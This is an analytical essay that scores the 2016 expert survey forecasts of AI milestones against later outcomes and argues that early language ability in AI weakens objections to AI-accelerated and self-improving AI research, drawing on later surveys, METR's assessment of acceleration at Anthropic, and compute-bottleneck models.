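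The first version of the paper also contains an apparent error in its breakdown of job forecasts by region. The breakdown puts the automation of truck driving 31 to 46 years away and surgery 10 to 20, while the abstract gives about 11 years for truck drivers and 37 for surgeons. The numbers fit the abstract if the row labelled "retail salesperson" is for truck drivers, "truck driver" is for surgeons and "surgeon" is for retail salespeople.

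### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares ten of the 2016 forecasts with the best available evidence of when AI could do each task. Most verdicts are from Levermore, who judged which milestones AI had publicly met by February 2023. The date for the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, is from Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The differences are counted from June 2016.

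| Task | Median forecast | When AI could do it | Basis | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not by February 2023 | Levermore | At least 1.1 years late |
| Answer factual questions using the web | 7.2 years (2023) | By February 2023 | Levermore | At least 0.5 years early |
| Transcribe speech with noise and varied accents | 7.8 years (2024) | By February 2023 | Levermore | At least 1.1 years early |
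| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 8 years (2024) | Probably 2023 or 2024 | Levermore for the earliest date, GPT-4 and its successors for the latest | Within about a year |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 years (2024) | By February 2023 | Levermore | At least 1.5 years early |
| Write a good school history essay | 9.6 years (2026) | Probably 2023 or 2024 | As for translation | 1 to 3 years early |
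| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 9.8 years (2026) | By February 2023 | Levermore | At least 3.1 years early |
| Write bestselling fiction | 33 years (2049) | No confirmed case by December 2026 | – | Unknown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 years (2050) | December 2025 | Axiom | About 24 years early |
| Prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 43.4 years (2059) | Partly, by autumn 2026 | The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs | About 33 years early, if this counts |

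Levermore's "yes" verdicts give only the latest date by which AI could first do a task. The Python task, for instance, was to write a sorting program from a definition of a sorted list and a few examples. OpenAI's Codex could probably have done that in mid-2021, about three years earlier than forecast. The dates for translation and essays are estimates. Levermore judged that AI could do neither by February 2023, but GPT-4 came out the next month and wrote fluently in many languages. Even if AI had managed translation only in late 2026, the forecast would have been off by less than three years.

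The Putnam forecast was off by much more, 24 years. The students sat the exam on 6 December 2025. Axiom's program, AxiomProver, received the problems as each part began and wrote its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it had solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the exam and solved the other four over the following days. Each problem is worth ten points, so eight perfect solutions would have earned 80. The best student scored 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, and AxiomProver matched that only with extra time. A stricter reading could put the date somewhat later, but this would hardly change the size of the error.

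The theorem milestone is harder to judge because it requires a machine to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with them itself. The 2026 proofs settled far harder questions than most papers in top journals do, but people had posed those questions long before. Even if AI took another ten years to meet the rest of the definition, the forecast would still have been more than 20 years too late.

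Nobody has clearly shown that AI can write a bestseller. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports on a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. The romance novelist Coral Hart said that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who can produce "a new book at least once a month", according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Producing many books doesn't meet the milestone, which requires fiction good enough to reach the *New York Times* list. A place on the list also depends on publicity, and an author who used AI may not admit it, so AI could meet the milestone without anyone being able to prove it.

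Of the ten tasks in the table, the researchers expected AI to master folding laundry first, nearly 38 years before producing publishable theorems. Language models controlling a simulated humanoid still failed at laundry in November 2026, although a robot built for folding might do better. AI has advanced faster in mathematics, probably because a computer can check the answers.

The forecasts also show how little the idea that language is AI-complete influenced these researchers, at least for ordinary language tasks. Someone who thought that good translation required general intelligence should have expected both at about the same time, but the median forecasts were 8 years for translation and 45 years for HLMI. However, the survey question covered only translation at the level of an untrained bilingual person, which someone could expect soon while still believing that full adult understanding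 requires general intelligence.

### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9, which Levermore calculated by estimating the chance the forecasts gave each milestone and adding up the chances.

A forecast can get the total right and still be wrong about which tasks will succeed. Levermore therefore calculated a Brier score, which measures the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

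B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore tested how the score would have changed if every forecast had been earlier or later. Making each predicted wait 1.5 times as long raised the score to about 0.27, and dividing each wait by 1.5 raised it to 0.29, so the overall pace they predicted was about right. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come sooner.

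The researchers gained little from that knowledge, though. A forecaster who expected nine successes but didn't know which, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The gain was small partly because Levermore rounded probabilities down. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, it counted as 10% in 2023. But the researchers also made some confident mistakes. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within six years, and Levermore judged that this had not happened.

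Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in robotics and games. Among researchers who named years, the median forecast was ten years each for transcription, Python programming and answering open-ended questions, and AI achieved all three in under seven.

Judging whether a milestone has been met is partly subjective. Levermore counted outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as unmet, while Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 program.

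### How the forecasts changed

Zhang and colleagues had surveyed researchers again in late 2019, with 296 usable responses. They replaced "feasible" in the questions with "achieved and made public", which is stricter but easier to verify. Even so, forecasts for 13 of the 18 tasks they compared moved earlier. The date for bestselling fiction moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of recent advances in language models. The original paper had put that milestone in 2049. Zhang and colleagues got 2059 by combining the same 2016 answers differently, so the choice of method alone can move a long-range forecast by ten years.

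The forecast for the Putnam competition moved 29 years earlier, and the one for publishable theorems moved 12 years earlier. The forecast for general human-level AI barely changed and was 2060, though most respondents in 2019 received a less demanding definition.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two further surveys, of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the original survey and 2060 in 2022, even though GPT-3 had appeared in between. In October 2023 it was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and seeing it in use probably changed more minds than GPT-3 had.

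Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 individual tasks with those made in 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. Part of this shift was unavoidable, because the surveys kept asking about the old tasks whether or not AI could already do them, and a forecast made in October 2023 cannot give a date before then. For example, the 2016 forecast for answering factual questions was mid-2023, so it could only move later, even though Levermore had already judged that AI could do the task. Disappointment with progress may explain some of the shift for robots and games. Between 2022 and 2023, however, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier.

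Researchers surveyed in 2023 still badly underestimated how soon AI would do advanced mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. AI had not written such a novel by the time of the survey, so their forecast implied that the mathematics would come in 2043 at the earliest. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

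The experts' forecast was more accurate for a task closer to AI research. They saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune an open language model without help. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were doing essentially this when they trained small models to be less sycophantic.

In 2023, forecasts still depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. This gap is larger than the 13-year difference between the forecasts in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

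### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest (2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the conference authors did. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their forecasts with the results.

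| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
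| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but much of its accuracy came from the survey's timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%, already above the median year-ahead forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The later respondents knew about o3 and raised their forecasts.

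These forecasters also had an easier job than the researchers in 2016, because they could extend a trend from a recent score. In 2016, nobody had a score for writing history essays. They did worse on revenue, which was nearly twice what they forecast. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accuracy in forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to believe.

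### Whether an intelligence explosion would follow

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers also judged how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

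In 2016, 12% of respondents thought it quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about an even chance, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The median falls almost exactly on the border between "about even" and "unlikely", and Grace and colleagues count it as "even chance" in all three surveys. Opinion on this question therefore changed little between 2022 and 2023, while the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer.

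The researchers also estimated what would happen after HLMI. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years. Within 30 years, it was 50% in the 2016 survey and 60% in the later ones.

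Most of these researchers therefore took an intelligence explosion seriously without expecting it to follow HLMI quickly. But all three questions were about AI that could already do every task, or nearly all research and development, so they did not cover whether a less capable system could start an intelligence explosion.

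## What the early arrival of language implies for self-improving AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI, although no system can do everything that people can. The objection to self-improving AI ruled this out. Its steps have fared differently:

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research needs natural language | Stands | Models have to read papers and instructions and describe experiments in words |
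| 2. Understanding language well enough for this needs full general intelligence | Falls for much of the work | Models that judge research proposals poorly can still write code and choose good experiments |
| 3. Full general intelligence in a machine is impossible or remote | No longer matters for the start | Less capable machines can help first |
| 4. Self-improving AI is therefore impossible or remote | Falls | It does not follow without step 2, and AI is already speeding up AI research |

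A defender could narrow step 2 to the claim that only a generally intelligent machine can do *all* of AI research. That may be true, since agents still write poor papers when they have no score to work toward. But the conclusion would no longer follow, because a machine can help improve AI without doing all of the research. If instead current models already have general intelligence, as Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argue, then the models' research isn't a counterexample to step 2. But step 3 would be false, so the argument would still fail.

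The objection also conflated whether self-improving AI is possible, when it could start and how fast it would go. If recursive self-improvement only means that each better system helps make the next, it is already happening. Claude writes most of the code at the company that builds its successors. Nobody has shown that the process could continue without people.

Self-improvement has no exact start date, but Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that meeting it requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's reviewers thought it plausible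 that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Sudden and gradual starts

People usually cited the claim that language is AI-complete as a reason for doubt, but it also implies that change would be sudden if it came. Suppose machines master language last. Until then they cannot read a paper or follow a colleague's instructions, so people do nearly all AI research. The first machine that can do these things can also do almost everything else, and its owner can run thousands of copies. AI research could then go from almost entirely human to mostly automated within a year.

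If machines learn language early, they can help with AI research long before they are generally intelligent. OpenAI's Codex wrote short functions in 2021, and by 2026 agents were running series of experiments while people still chose most of the questions. Research speeds up a little at first and more each year, so people have time to notice the change.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described the sudden version, in which a feedback loop begins only once AI reaches human level. AI systems would then help to build better ones, funding would increase, and developers could copy a skill from one system to another without repeating the training. Even if nobody improved the software, faster hardware would speed up the machine's thinking. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a machine that started at human speed would think 16 times as fast after six years.

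A machine can pass quickly through the range of human ability in a single skill. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that in about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But AI research takes many skills, and machines reach human level in them at different times. They could write good code well before they could judge a research proposal. Even if machines take only a year to pass through the human range in each skill, they can take much longer to do so in all of them.

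A gradual start can still lead to sudden change later. Under the bottleneck formula, automating half of the work can at most double the speed of research, while automating 99% could make it up to 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration could therefore come near the end, when AI takes over the last few steps.

### Automating research piece by piece

In the older picture, self-improvement begins with a seed AI, a single program that understands its own design and rewrites it, so that the improved version can do the same. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that nobody needs such a program to automate AI research. The work consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of these takes every human ability. Engineers can automate them one at a time. In simplified form, Drexler's argument is:

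1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, a little at a time.

The argument is valid, but Drexler assumes its first premise, which a sceptic would deny. His more useful point requires only that engineers can automate some of the tasks, because this speeds up the work of automating others. By 2017 software could already search for better network designs and training algorithms, as long as people defined the search space. Drexler expected defining search spaces and making fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". In 2026 judgement was still the part of research where models lagged furthest behind people.

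Drexler also argued that a seed AI would be unlikely to surprise the field, because any machine able to rewrite itself would have less capable predecessors that developers would use to speed up their ordinary research. The field would already be moving quickly by the time a true seed AI was possible. In Drexler's view, the assumption that an intelligence explosion has to wait for self-improving agents had encouraged "skepticism and complacency". Anyone who relied on the objection from language made the same mistake of overlooking machines that could do part of the work while waiting for one that could do everything.

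Developers have largely followed the path Drexler described. A released model normally keeps the same weights while it works. It improves AI by writing code or creating training data for other models, as Claude Sonnet 5 did for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, not by editing itself.

Drexler was less accurate about the tools. He expected developers to combine many specialised systems, and thought AI research could produce general-purpose agents but would not need them. In practice, the same general model can read papers, write code and run experiments. This is in large part because people write about nearly every step of research, so a model that learns to predict text picks up some of the skills for each.

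### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Even if language models could never do better research than people, that would limit the quality of their work but not the amount. A company could run thousands of copies of a model as good as its best researcher, and each copy might work many times as fast. Someone who accepts that language models can help with research may still expect them to stop at human level, reasoning that a system that learns from human writing can at best produce what people could have written, and so cannot take AI research further than people could.

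Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, which is easy. A model that has read only "8,633 =" has to work out which two primes give that product. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time. Scientific papers pose a similar problem, because the scientists ran the experiment before they wrote down the result, but a model has to predict the result from the preceding text.

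A model that predicts human mistakes need not be as error-prone as people are. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes and reproduce them on stage.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Critics in the discussion below the essay called this comparison confused, because people's tasks have no upper limit either, and a more intelligent person would do better at most of them. But they accepted that the training task keeps rewarding better predictions after a model passes human level.

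This shows that the training task has no built-in ceiling at human level, but not that any model will exceed it. Very few words in ordinary text depend on finding prime factors, so learning to find them would barely lower a model's average loss. A model that did learn something people don't know would still write as people do, mistakes included, unless further training changed that.

Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids both problems, because the reward depends on whether an answer is right, not on whether a person would have given it. Bensinger and colleagues cite DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. In three days it went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person. Language models have since done original work too. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no training text contained a proof. Learning from human text therefore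 does not keep a model at or below human level in everything.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Models may stay near or below human level for longer at choosing research questions than at Go, proofs or programming, because those have rules or tests that separate success from failure and choosing a question does not.

### Objections that never depended on language

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated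 speedup is uncertain, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong it is.

A doubling of research speed could be the start of an explosion or close to the most that AI will ever add. Much depends on diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build and that each generation makes research twice as fast.

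| Work needed for each generation, compared with the one before | Months to build the first four generations | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Speeds up sharply |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down |

AI helps equally in every row, so the trend depends only on how fast the work grows. The trend in the top row cannot continue for long, because infinitely many generations would have to fit into two years.

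Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but that finding covers only a short period. According to Wilks, Bostrom compared improving an AI to doing a jigsaw, in which the corners and edges go quickly, the middle slowly, and the last few pieces quickly again. If AI research is like this, a fast start is a poor guide to how long the middle will take.

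Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten and computing stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. Allowing for this extra computing lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than half. One could credit AI with some of the effect of the extra computing, since AI made it worth having. But if companies run short of chips, better AI researchers will speed up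 progress less.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast. Researchers must speed up by even more than that, because they also depend on computing power for experiments and good ideas get harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, a large speed-up for one doubling of progress.

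Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But in the same model, AI's contribution to labour has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, which is a reason for caution.

Even very fast progress in AI might change the rest of the world slowly. In a small pilot survey published in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding prediction records. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would outdo researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, their estimates moved close together, to 20.5% and 18%.

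The two groups disagreed far more about society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give good reasons to expect AI to affect society slowly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also take self-improvement seriously, and want to test claims about it so that people get early warning. Most existing tests use tasks with checkable answers, and Kapoor et al. see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks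 and on open-ended ones.

Most of the delays they describe come after the research is finished. An AI company can let agents run more of its experiments without waiting for a regulator, so slow institutions limit AI research less than they limit medicine. These institutions still affect AI research indirectly, because faster research needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers.

### How far to distrust other objections

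Dan Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptical arguments show at most that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. He adds that those people have often made better forecasts than their critics. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached one in July 2025.

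After such failures, it is tempting to dismiss every claim about what AI cannot do. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how much one failure should count. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the experts who make such claims are either reliable, in which case 90% of their claims hold up, or unreliable, in which case 40% do. If we start with even odds, we expect 65% of their claims to hold up. We then pick one claim at random and find that it failed:

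P(reliable | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/7

The chance that the experts are reliable has fallen from 50% to 1/7, or about 14%. Our trust in their next claim has therefore fallen from 65% to about 47% (1/7 × 90% + 6/7 × 40%).

That is a large drop, but nobody picked the claim about language at random. People remember it because it failed so visibly. Suppose instead that a critic searches ten of the experts' claims for a failure and tells us only that at least one failed. Reliable experts will have at least one failure among ten claims 65% of the time, and unreliable experts almost always will. The chance that the experts are reliable then falls only to 39%, and our trust in a new claim falls from 65% to 60%.

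Some doubts have held up better, at least about timing. Robots have been slower to master laundry than researchers expected in 2016. Optimists have been wrong too, for instance about what success at chess would bring.

The calculation also treats every claim alike, but asking why a claim failed is more useful. Bostrom did this in 1998 to defend AI after decades of disappointment. Researchers had used computers that performed about a million operations per second. He estimated that human-level AI needed at least 100 trillion, which is 100 million times as many. Bostrom argued that because hardware was catching up, the old failures were no argument against future success.

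The doubts about language also failed for identifiable reasons. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write down everything a translation program needed to know, and Chomsky's argument against statistics applied only to crude models. Each had a good case against one method and concluded that no similar machine could succeed. Anyone who argues that machines will never judge research well, because nobody can write down the rules of good judgement, is repeating Bar-Hillel's mistake. Diminishing returns and chip shortages could slow research whether or not machines understand language, so the success of language models is almost no evidence against these concerns.
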